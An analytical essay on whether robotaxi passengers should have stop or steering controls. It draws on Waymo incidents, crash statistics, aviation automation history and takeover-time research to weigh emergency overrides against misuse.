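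Rose Peterson was riding in a Waymo during San Francisco's 2026 Fourth of July fireworks, which drew a peaceful crowd of more than 100,000. The car had stopped at a junction when a man ran into the road, put down a firework and lit it. Peterson needed the car to stay where it was, but it drove forward and the firework exploded underneath it, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), another New York Times report. The car smelled as if it were burning but kept going until it stalled at another junction, where Peterson and her fiancé got out and walked.

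A likely explanation is that the man had been the obstacle, and that the software treated the lane as clear once he moved away from the small object on the ground. Peterson could see what the man was lighting, so a stop button would have been the right control before the explosion. It would still have been useful afterwards to anyone who wanted to get out of a car that might be on fire.

The people directing traffic needed to clear the roads. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to restrict where people could hail its cars, and had a team ready to take manual control of stuck ones. Even so, the first reports of stalled Waymos reached the centre more than two hours before the fireworks began. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic to reach cars with flat batteries, and the city's emergency management department wrote that it took two hours to clear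 the vehicles. Waymo said the disruption had several causes and that its cars had contributed to the congestion.

### Armed scenes

A Waymo carrying a passenger drove into a police operation in Los Angeles in late November 2025. At about 3:40 a.m., officers were making a high-risk arrest after a chase involving a stolen vehicle. Waymo said the car came to a street blocked by police vehicles and turned into an area that was still open, where other cars were also driving (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025, *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff*). The suspect was on the ground, surrendering. Waymo said its car was in the area for about 15 seconds, and police said it had not affected the arrest (*Self-Driving Waymo Taxi Enters LAPD Standoff Scene*, 2025).

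Fifteen seconds is little time for a passenger to work out what is happening, and stopping could have left the car between the officers and the suspect. The passenger was better off with the car moving and turning away, as it did. If someone had started shooting, the passenger might have wanted the car to speed up or reverse, and a stop button can't make it do either.

On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin's nightlife district. A Waymo on its way to pick up a rider nearby tried to make a U-turn, stopped across the road and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a bystander's video in which a woman pleads with the car to go and a man suggests getting into it.

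About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo. He was able to get in about 30 seconds later. While talking to the company, he then took nearly a minute to disengage the driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance crew had meanwhile looked for another route, and a spokesperson for the ambulance service told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the incident did not significantly affect patient care.

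The procedure worked about as well as its designers could have hoped. The officer had the right training, the company answered promptly, and the car had a steering wheel. The drive was short, so most of the time went on gaining access and switching off the system. A control that any bystander could use would have been faster, but at a shooting the gunman could also use it to escape in the car.

Someone also shot at a second Waymo in Austin while it was carrying a passenger, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The entry, an AI-generated summary, does not state whether the car drove on or whether the passenger tried to make it.

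### When responders have to drive

By March 2026, journalists had found at least six cases in which first responders had to move a Waymo, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. The true number is probably higher, because Waymo declined to say how often this happens. According to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency management department, complained that rescue crews were becoming the company's default roadside assistance.

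One of the six cases resembles an evacuation. In August 2025, a fire on a freeway at Redwood City, south of San Francisco, held up a Waymo with a passenger aboard. The highway patrol turned the traffic around. A Waymo employee said by phone that the car could not turn around, and asked for officers to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger. An officer drove the car to a car park about 30 minutes after the call.

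The passenger and the police both wanted the car to follow the other traffic back the way it had come. That meant driving the wrong way on a freeway, which is normally dangerous, so there is good reason for the software to rule it out. The police instruction made it safe, but only a person could act on that instruction. If the steering wheel had responded, a passenger who could drive could have left with the other traffic. If the fire had been spreading along the road, half an hour might have been too long to wait for an officer.

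Police in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco have told PERF, a police research organisation, that automated vehicles struggle with irregular street closures and do not always respond properly to officers directing traffic. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA wrote of a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Waymo says it has trained more than 30,000 first responders worldwide to deal with its cars. This training helps when one car blocks one street, as in Austin, but cannot help much when the company must also release each car and its staff are not answering, as during the San Francisco power failure.

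### Closed freeway lanes

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo from San Mateo to San Francisco when it entered a highway construction zone where workers had closed the right lane. The car swerved through the cones, accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane, and wove past a truck and workers while highway patrol officers sounded their sirens and shouted at it to stop. The couple saw the danger but could not stop the car. Slade pressed a button to call support, and nobody answered until the car had left the highway by itself. He told CBS News that he had thought they were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

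This incident is stronger evidence for a passenger stop control than any of the floods. Slade had time to recognise the problem and press a button, but his button called a person, who did not answer, when it needed to apply the brakes. The officers outside also wanted the car to stop. Stopping would have been fairly safe, because the cones separated the closed lane from the traffic. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car that brakes firmly (5 metres per second squared) stops in about 84 metres and just under six seconds. Slade's car might still have passed some of the workers, but it would not have driven through the rest of the zone.

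Waymo's option to pull over might not have been enough, because the software chooses where to pull over and had just misidentified which lane was open. An immediate stop does not depend on the software identifying the lane correctly. That is an advantage if the lane is closed, but stopping in an open lane is a serious risk.

A crash in October 2025 shows the danger of stopping in a traffic lane. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It could not continue and stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past, but after two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV steering around the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Two people in the truck complained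 of back pain. A frightened passenger could cause the same kind of crash by pressing a stop button.

Slade's ride was one of many such incidents. On 18 May, seven Waymos drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused its freeway service and in June recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles. Potter (2026) writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company's recall report describes more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones.

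The report gives two possible causes. The software could fail to recognise a construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, better sensors would not fix the problem, because the car may have detected the cones and still driven between them to avoid something the software ranked as more dangerous.

Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, using their cars to hold traffic back while crews cleared debris from the road ahead. Several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars before it stayed behind them. The highway patrol said it had no communication with the company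 about the incident.

Those officers needed to stop the car, not move it as the officer in Austin did. The Austin procedure would not have helped them, because nobody can scan a QR code on a car travelling along a freeway. They could block it only by putting their own vehicles in its path.

These incidents led to California's freeway ban, which took effect on 11 November but became public only on the 17th. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban has no end date and will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. These specialists can take control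 of the car, which Slade could not do.

### What Waymo's crash rates can settle

Waymo responded to the ban by saying that the encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It usually answers criticism by citing its crash record, which is good. The company estimates that through 2025 its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In March 2026 it claimed a 90% reduction in the most serious crashes, and by November it was claiming 95%.

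These claims have some outside support. Understanding AI reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and when the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always excessive caution. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling.

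These figures are a good reason to ride in a Waymo on an ordinary evening, but they leave out Fulop's and Slade's cars and the cars stranded in floods, because those cars hit nobody. If the ambulance in Austin had arrived too late to save someone, that death would not have counted as a Waymo crash either. Austin's records show how much crash counts can miss. The city has logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including collisions, blocked traffic and ignored police directions, but it recorded only two crashes involving such a car in 2024.

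An average can also hide poor performance in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, one of them in an emergency such as a flood or a riot. Waymo's cars cover the same distance with 18 injury crashes, three of them in emergencies. Waymo could then truthfully report 82% fewer injury crashes, even though its cars had three times as many in emergencies. Nobody outside the company has the data to tell whether the real figures look like this. The estimates to the end of 2025 are particularly weak evidence about freeways, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November of that year.

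Emergencies that are rare per trip can still happen often across a fleet. Waymo provides about half a million trips a week, or 26 million a year. If one trip in a million involved an attack that held the car in place, there would be 26 such attacks a year, or one every two weeks. If passengers wrongly used an emergency control on one trip in 100,000, they would do so 260 times a year, ten times the number of attacks. Some of those mistakes would be harmless stops on quiet streets, but others could leave a car standing in a freeway lane.

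## The arguments about how much authority an occupant should have

If passengers can use a control during a flood or an attack, they can also use it by mistake, for fun or while drunk. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which commands the car will accept, and from whom.

### Koopman's cases

*I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (Koopman, 2022) collects reasons why a passenger might want to overrule the software. A passenger may need to get out because the cabin is on fire, another passenger has become threatening, or someone is having a claustrophobia attack. Koopman thinks a car should sometimes honour such a request mid-trip, although it should probably stop before letting anyone out.

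Other passengers need a stopped car to move, for example because an attacker is approaching at a traffic light. Koopman also considers a passenger who suspects that the police officer stopping the car is a criminal in disguise. That passenger might want the car to keep going until an emergency dispatcher confirms the stop is genuine. The same control would let a suspect flee from real police.

His last case is a town on fire, where the occupant may prefer driving through heavy smoke to staying. The car would have to drive outside its operating limits, perhaps with damaged equipment, and the occupant would have to accept a smaller safety margin.

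Koopman doubts that anyone could write a complete list of such reasons, and he considers it intractable to weigh them all in advance. The same request can be foolish or sensible depending on the circumstances. Getting out on a bridge with no pavement is usually a bad idea, but it is sensible if the battery is burning. A developer therefore can't store a list of valid reasons in the car and program it to refuse everything else, and the car couldn't determine the reason from a button press anyway.

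If a passenger in an ordinary taxi shouts "stop" in a fast lane, the driver can ask why, look around and pull onto the hard shoulder. Koopman later told Gazetteer SF, for *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, that human drivers are also the "captain of the ship", responsible for whatever happens on board. A computer that can only navigate traffic does not replace them in that role.

### Children, drunk adults and people who cannot drive

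Koopman thinks an eight-year-old should probably not be able to get out of a school vehicle in the middle of a highway to avoid going to school. But a 14-year-old might be mature enough to demand that the vehicle stop before flood water, or to get a younger sibling out of a smoke-filled cabin. Some US states license drivers at 14 in special cases. Koopman wonders whether riders might need training or even a "rider license" to use override controls.

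Licensed adults can be just as difficult to plan for, because many take taxis when they are too drunk to drive. A car that disables its override for drunk passengers needs a way to recognise them, and it may leave one of them without a stop button in front of a flooded underpass. A law against riding drunk in a car with an override would rule out one of the best uses of a robotaxi.

Some passengers will not be awake to use any control. According to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, company protocols often require remote staff to call 911 when a rider does not respond. Dispatchers in Austin treat the call as a possible heart attack if staff cannot tell whether the rider is breathing. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital.

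Requiring a sober, licensed driver on every trip and fitting manual controls is the simplest way to guarantee that someone competent can take over, but it would exclude many of the people who stand to gain most from the technology. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), two law professors, want policymakers to use robotaxis to expand mobility for people with disabilities and people with low incomes. A blind passenger gains little from a robotaxi that needs a sighted driver, and someone who has to pay for a driver has little reason to choose a robotaxi over an ordinary taxi.

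Giving every occupant full control would let a blind passenger travel alone, but it would also let a 13-year-old travel alone and try the steering wheel. Koopman mentions passengers who might stop a car to block traffic or get out in a place closed to the public.

A company can avoid both problems by giving passengers no control at all. Passengers then depend on the software and on remote staff. Koopman expects remote staff to be expensive and too slow in urgent cases, and he doubts they can solve every safety problem.

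How much authority to give an occupant seems hardest to decide when a stop button and a steering wheel are treated as the same kind of control. A child can press a stop button correctly, but steering around a fallen tree requires someone who can drive. A company could therefore let almost anyone stop the car but very few people steer it.

### When the car should obey: an illustration

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that a passenger's request is justified. *B* is the harm that the car avoids by obeying a justified request, and *H* is the harm that it causes by obeying a mistaken one. If the car refuses, the expected harm is *pB*. If it obeys, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. Obeying is better when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as

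*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose the passenger asks the car to stop, and a needless stop does one-ninth of the harm that a justified stop prevents. The threshold is then 1/(9 + 1), or 0.1, so the car should stop if more than one such request in ten is justified.

Now suppose the passenger asks the car to drive on through people or smoke. A mistake could kill someone, so let *H* be four times *B*. The threshold rises to 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8, so the car should obey only if it is at least 80% sure that the passenger is right.

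Emergencies are rare, so *p* is very small. Suppose that in 500,000 rides, about a week of Waymo's trips, passengers press the button in five real emergencies and press it by mistake on 500 other rides. Only 5 of the 505 presses are justified, or about 1%, which is well below both thresholds. The share is this low even though passengers press the button by mistake on only one ride in a thousand.

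A stop button can still make sense when only 1% of stops are justified, if a needless stop does less than a hundredth of the harm that a justified one prevents. That is plausible on a quiet street, where a needless stop delays a few people by half a minute and a justified one may save someone from drowning. It is much less plausible in a freeway lane, as the 2025 crash near the Golden Gate Bridge showed.

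The car can also take its surroundings into account. Suppose four of the five real emergencies involve water that its sensors have detected, but only five of the 500 mistaken presses happen near water. Then four of the nine presses near water are justified, or 44%. That is high enough to justify stopping, but not driving on through people or smoke. The method helps least when the sensors have missed the hazard, which is when the passenger most needs an override.

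Requiring a second press to confirm would prevent some mistaken presses. If it prevented nine in ten, 5 of the remaining 55 presses would be justified, or about 9%. But if confirming takes one second, a car at 40 mph travels another 18 metres.

### False alarms from emergency buttons

The 500 mistaken presses are invented, but real figures exist for a different emergency button. Newer European cars have eCall, which phones the emergency services after a serious crash or when an occupant presses a button. According to RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025), occupants triggered more than 85% of British eCalls in 2024 by hand, and about three-quarters of those were false alarms. In Finland, the transport agency Traficom puts the share of false manual calls as high as 94%. According to EENA's *10 years of eCall in the EU*, only 15% of all eCalls, automatic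 and manual, in 15 countries in 2024 were for real emergencies (53,682 of 356,746).

About 6% to 25% of manual presses in Finland and Britain were therefore genuine, more than the 1% in the illustration. The comparison is loose, because eCall users may be reporting a crash or illness that has already happened, while a passenger with a stop button has to predict one. A false eCall also wastes a dispatcher's time but does not stop a car in traffic.

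The benefits are harder to count than the false alarms. Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues (2026) studied Finland's eCall system during 2019–2023 and did not identify any accident in which it had prevented a death. They still expect it to save one life a year as more cars have it. A passenger stop button could likewise produce many recorded false alarms for years without a provable rescue.

### Where the calculation is too simple

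The formula treats a justified stop as harmless, but a passenger who is right about the water can still be hit from behind. *B* should therefore be the harm avoided minus any harm the stop causes. If the water is already rising around the car, stopping may do more harm than it prevents. In that case *B* is negative, and the car should not stop, however certain the passenger is that there is an emergency.

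The car can obey the occupant, refuse, wait for more information or call a remote employee, but waiting can also be dangerous. A ten-second check is reasonable when the car is stopped in a quiet street and someone is shouting outside. At 40 mph, the car travels about 180 metres in that time and may reach a flood ahead before anyone answers.

The formula also adds up harms to different people. If the car pushes through a crowd, the passenger escapes but a pedestrian may lose a foot. Most people would not accept that outcome just because the total harm was slightly lower, especially if the pedestrian had nothing to do with the attack.

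Somebody also has to estimate *p*, and if the car's software does, the passenger's ability to take over depends on the system that may have caused the problem. But giving the passenger final authority is not always better. In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probability theory to examine the common principle that humans must have final authority over automation. They concluded that whether the principle is correct depends on the context, and that it may sometimes be right for a machine to take authority from a person.

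### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

A person with the authority to take over also needs the ability to do so, and automation tends to weaken that ability. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in factories and power plants, with some examples from aircraft. She pointed out that designers who think human operators are unreliable try to remove them from the system, but leave them the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. The operator then has little to do on a normal day and has to handle the hardest cases when something goes wrong.

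Operators also lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the output swing around the target. After a long time watching a machine do the work, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. A driver who takes the wheel after months of automated commuting could make the same kind of error, steering too far one way and then too far back. Conditions are probably worse than usual at that moment, so the driver needs more skill than before.

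An operator also needs to know what is happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. People who must act at once can use only a minimum of information. Watching the machine continuously is not a reliable solution, because even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

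Bainbridge wrote about employees whom a company could train, and she thought the most successful automated systems might require the most operator training because people so rarely had to intervene. Robotaxi passengers get no such training, and some have never driven. At the illustration's rate of one real emergency per 100,000 rides, a person who takes two rides a day would experience one about every 137 years.

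In an emergency, she argued, shutdown should be automatic if it is simple and cheap. A person can do it if the process can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. She wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within a few seconds. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

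By that standard, a passenger's stop button can only be a backup when a car is heading for deep water at 40 mph, because the software should stop the car itself. Passengers can help more in slower emergencies, such as a ten-minute attack or a car stuck in a shallow flood, because they have time to look around and think.

Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A car that drives steadily towards a flood is failing without making it obvious. *Ironies of Automation* is more than 40 years old, but the problems it describes have not gone away. A 2017 review in an IEEE journal was titled *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

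### What aircraft makers decided

Aircraft makers have had to decide how far a trained person may overrule software when stopping is impossible. In normal operation, an Airbus with electronic flight controls blocks pilot inputs that would stall the aircraft, fly it too fast, bank it too steeply or overload its structure. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) reports that accidents involving loss of control in flight are 89% less common in the latest generations of aircraft with such protections. The figure is Airbus' own, and newer aircraft have other improvements too. Airbus also lists Boeing's 777 and 787 as having flight envelope protection, so the figure probably does not show whose version is safer.

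Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, compared Airbus and Boeing for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union. He calls the Airbus limits "hard" because pilots cannot exceed them, and the Boeing limits "soft". In a Boeing 777, the controls become heavier and warnings appear as the pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who keeps pulling can go past it.

The association tested both designs with an emergency climb away from simulated terrain. In the Airbus A330, pilots could pull the stick all the way back and let the computers find the steepest safe response. They reached the target climb faster and more consistently than in the Boeing 777. The test pilots still preferred soft limits, because the designers might not have foreseen every situation. Rogers admits that this was a subjective judgement, and a pilots' union has an interest in pilot authority.

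The landing of an Airbus A320 in Warsaw in 1993 is an example of an unforeseen situation. The runway was wet, and the wheels skimmed over the water, carrying too little weight for the software to register that the aircraft had landed. The software therefore blocked reverse thrust and the other systems for slowing down. The designers had added that block to stop pilots from using these systems in the air. The pilots knew they were on the ground but could not override it. By the time the systems became available, there was not enough runway left to stop.

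Rogers argues that a designer who prevents all overrides would have to anticipate every contingency, which nobody can do. Rogers would keep the hard limits for normal use and add a switch that lets the pilot exceed them in an emergency. A robotaxi passenger who can see that a street is flooded is in a similar position to that pilot. Koopman similarly doubts that anyone can list every good reason to leave a car.

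Other accidents show how pilots can misuse automation or misunderstand it. Rudisill's NASA report, *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, describes an A320 whose crew, confident in the aircraft's protections, flew into trees during a low pass at an air show in Habsheim in 1988. In Nagoya in 1994, another crew accidentally switched the autopilot to a mode for aborting a landing. They pushed the control column to lower the nose while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise it. Pushing the column would normally have disconnected the autopilot, but not in that mode at low altitude. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed.

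Rudisill believes the Nagoya crew could have recovered by leaving the autopilot in charge or by disconnecting it completely. A car that lets a passenger turn the wheel while the software keeps steering could create the same conflict between person and software. An override has to take over from the software completely and make that clear to the passenger.

Even a simple request can cause confusion. IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* covers a dispute in which riders said they could not get out of a stopped Waymo. The company replied that they had pressed "pull over" themselves and could have left at any time. If Waymo is right, the control worked but the passengers didn't understand what it had done.

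Much of the comparison with aviation doesn't apply to robotaxi passengers. Airline pilots train for emergencies repeatedly, know the aircraft and have instruments in front of them. A 777 pilot who exceeds a soft limit is often already at the controls, while a passenger starts from the back seat with no feel for the car's speed or steering. Under US rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and direct responsibility for it, while a passenger who has paid for a ride has neither authority over the car nor responsibility for it.

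Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can often stop safely, so a passenger needs much less skill than a pilot to do something useful. The comparison supports a stop control that works in situations the designers did not anticipate, but it is a weak argument for giving an untrained passenger the steering wheel.

### The case against occupant control, and the reply

The best argument against occupant control is that it transfers control from an automated system with a good safety record to whoever booked the car. That person may be 14, drunk or half asleep, and in most cases will be wrong to intervene. The mistake may hurt people outside the car, who never agreed to the risk. Passengers in ordinary taxis have no brake pedal either, and few people object.

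Giving occupants controls can also help attackers. A carjacker has less to gain from threatening a passenger who can't drive the car, just as a robber has less to gain from threatening a shop assistant who can't open the safe.

Supporters of an override can answer the taxi comparison by pointing out that a taxi passenger can shout at the driver. A robotaxi passenger can contact remote staff, but Koopman told Gazetteer SF that the staff would probably need more time to understand the situation than the rider has. He suggested that a small team of crisis specialists with full driving control might work better.

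The safety record is also only an average, and passengers mostly want to intervene when something seems wrong. Many of them will be mistaken, but the software is more likely than usual to be wrong at those moments. In Axios' *Future of Mobility*, Koopman says people have an "amazing ability to muddle through" new and uncertain situations, where he considers machine learning weakest. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that variation in how people act is an asset, and that training, procedures and automation would rarely work without it.

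These replies are strong enough to justify a stop button. The passenger has to do little to use it, and an attacker gains little from it because one person can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. The car could delay the stop for a few seconds if it is in a fast lane beside a hard shoulder, but it should not ignore the button, since the passenger may have seen something the software missed. Elliot Slade's ride through the closed freeway lane is the clearest case for such a button.

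Deciding when to let passengers out is harder, because a locked door protects a passenger from a man with a knife but traps one in a burning cabin. The passenger usually knows which danger is worse, so the car should normally open once it has stopped. One exception is a child in a car stopped on a highway, when the doors should stay locked unless the car is on fire. Passengers also need to know that they may not be able to get back in. Gazetteer SF reported a bystander's account of women who got out of a Waymo while men were jumping on it and were then locked out.

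The objections are much stronger against letting passengers steer a car or order it through a crowd. Many robotaxi passengers don't know how to drive, whereas people who improvise in an emergency on the road usually do.

Even a stop button leaves open who is responsible when a stop causes a crash. Koopman says the industry is not ready to answer such questions. A company that has to pay for every crash that follows a passenger's stop has a reason to leave out the button, but if the passenger has to pay, a 14-year-old who sees water ahead may hesitate to press it.

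## Experiments on how long a takeover takes

A stop button or steering wheel helps only if someone can use it before the car reaches the hazard. Researchers have timed takeovers in well over a hundred experiments, nearly always with a driver in a simulator who receives a warning. The results apply fairly well to a Level 3 driver responding to a takeover request, but they are probably too optimistic for a robotaxi passenger who has to notice floodwater unaided.

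### A typical experiment

*Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) used a common design. At Delft University of Technology, 57 licensed drivers sat in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the participant watched a blue box move around and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position. In the hardest version of this side task, participants had to compare each position with the one two steps back.

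After 30 to 60 seconds, the participant heard three beeps and saw the words "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen. Two crashed vehicles blocked the lane seven seconds ahead, or about 194 metres at that speed. The participant had to stop the side task, take control, move into the left lane, pass the wreck and return to the right lane.

Takeover time was the time from the request until the participant turned the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressed a pedal past 10% of its travel. The steering threshold excludes small movements made when a hand settles on the wheel. Each participant practised for ten minutes and then took control nine times, with varying amounts of traffic and versions of the side task.

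Other researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver's hands touch the wheel or the driver presses a button. If a driver grips the wheel after 1.5 seconds and starts steering after 2.5, either number could be reported as the takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines the endpoint as the first deliberate steering or braking, because touching the wheel may be little more than a reflex.

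### From the warning to the first input

Takeover time runs from the takeover request until the driver steers or brakes. If she is reading a message on her phone when the request sounds, she has to hear it, look up and work out what is wrong, for example that the lorry ahead is standing still. Then she has to decide whether to brake or change lanes. She also has to put the phone down, reach for the wheel and move her foot to the brake.

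Some of these steps overlap, since the driver's hands can move while the eyes search the road. The movement alone can take a large part of the time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the side task to the controls than to perceive and understand the signal.

A fast first input does not prove that the driver has understood the situation, because she may brake at the warning beeps before she sees a lorry ahead. Green points out in *Takeover Time* that brake lights show a driver at a glance that there is a danger and where it is, while a beep is usually an arbitrary signal.

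### The largest meta-analysis

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of Level 2 or higher automation in which drivers had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Data from the 4,556 participants gave 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The shortest and longest takeover times came from very different tasks. In one experiment near the short end of the range, participants had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. The participants who took longest had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

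The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the 520 means differ from one another, not how much individual drivers differ. Two groups can both average 2.7 seconds even if everyone in one takes between 2.5 and 2.9 seconds and some people in the other take eight. Liang and colleagues describe the data as 520 takeovers, so the range seems to run from the fastest driver to the slowest. But the top of the range, 19.79 seconds, is an average, so the slowest drivers must have taken longer.

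To find out what makes takeovers faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study and averaged the differences.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Larger time budget instead of a smaller one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no side task | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
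| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request instead of a visual one only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and audible requests each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain. The researchers found no consistent effect of age, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people of about 70.

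When the same study tested drivers with and without a takeover request, the request made them faster. Across all the studies, groups that received a request averaged 2.75 seconds, compared with 2.40 seconds for groups that did not. That comparison is misleading because the studies without a request tended to use Level 2 systems, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road already.

The effect of practice matters for emergencies because someone who first has to take over during a wildfire has not practiced. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the takeover times come from participants who had just practiced.

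### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model that combines the conditions. It predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time, so each condition multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds.

Take a Level 3 driver who is watching a film on a mounted screen when an audible request warns of a collision less than eight seconds away. The model starts at 1.0620, adds 0.2850 for Level 3 and 0.0975 for the visual task, and subtracts 0.2129 for the audible request and 0.4658 for high urgency:

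1.0620 + 0.2850 + 0.0975 − 0.2129 − 0.4658 = 0.7658

The predicted takeover time is exp(0.7658), or 2.15 seconds. If the driver is holding the phone, the exponent rises by 0.2310 and the time by 26%, to 2.71 seconds. If the driver also has to watch for nearby traffic, the exponent rises by another 0.1821, which brings the time to 3.25 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 90 metres in 3.25 seconds, 30 metres more than in 2.15 seconds.

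Removing the audible request as well raises the prediction to 4.02 seconds, or about 112 metres of travel. This is the model's closest approximation of a hazard the car has missed, but it is a rough one, because most groups without an audible request received some other signal.

These predictions are rough. The model estimates that the differences between studies not explained by the listed conditions have a variance of 0.1357 on the logarithmic scale, or a standard deviation of about 0.37. If many laboratories repeated the baseline experiment, about a third could expect a mean takeover time below 1.5 seconds or above 3.1 seconds. The model is better at showing that holding a phone slows people down than at predicting the exact time in a particular car.

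### Why urgent takeovers are faster

People take over sooner when they have less time. In the meta-analysis, groups averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. A driver with 20 seconds left may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel.

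A short time budget may still be unsafe, because a driver who takes over sooner may have less time left for the manoeuvre. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013) at 120 km/h, listed in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds with a five-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second budget. That left 2.90 seconds, or about 97 metres at a constant speed, with the shorter budget and 4.11 seconds, or 137 metres, with the longer one. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 111 metres to stop from 120 km/h. At that rate, the average driver would stop in time with the longer budget but would hit the obstacle with the shorter one unless they braked harder or steered around it.

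Hurrying can also make the driving worse. In *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, Goodridge, Gonçalves and Arabian (2026) tested 37 drivers using a hands-off Level 2 system. The car ahead slowed down so that a collision was either three or five seconds away. Drivers with three seconds responded faster but steered more erratically afterwards.

Short time budgets also make measured takeover times shorter, because they exclude slow takeovers. If an obstacle is three seconds away, a successful takeover after four seconds can't be recorded, because the car has already hit the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues note that some participants did not react at all, and that the reported means left them out. If nine drivers respond after 2.5 seconds and a tenth crashes without touching the controls, the mean takeover time is still 2.5 seconds.

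### Slow drivers and the average

A time budget that is comfortable for the average driver could still leave many others too little time. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, since nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but a few people take very long. These slow responses made the mean about 12% higher than the median in studies that reported both.

Liang and colleagues list the spread between individual drivers for some experiments. In one by Körber and colleagues (2016), older drivers talking on the phone in medium traffic took an average of 3.25 seconds, the same as the slower driver in the worked example, with a standard deviation of 1.41 seconds. This standard deviation describes individual drivers, unlike the 1.45 seconds in the meta-analysis, so the two figures are close only by coincidence.

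If these times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for data with a long tail, about one driver in ten takes more than five seconds and one in 50 takes more than seven. With a seven-second budget, the average driver has nearly four seconds left for the manoeuvre. One in ten has less than two, and one in 50 reaches the obstacle before doing anything. The exact shares depend on the assumed distribution, but any long tail means that some drivers have too little time.

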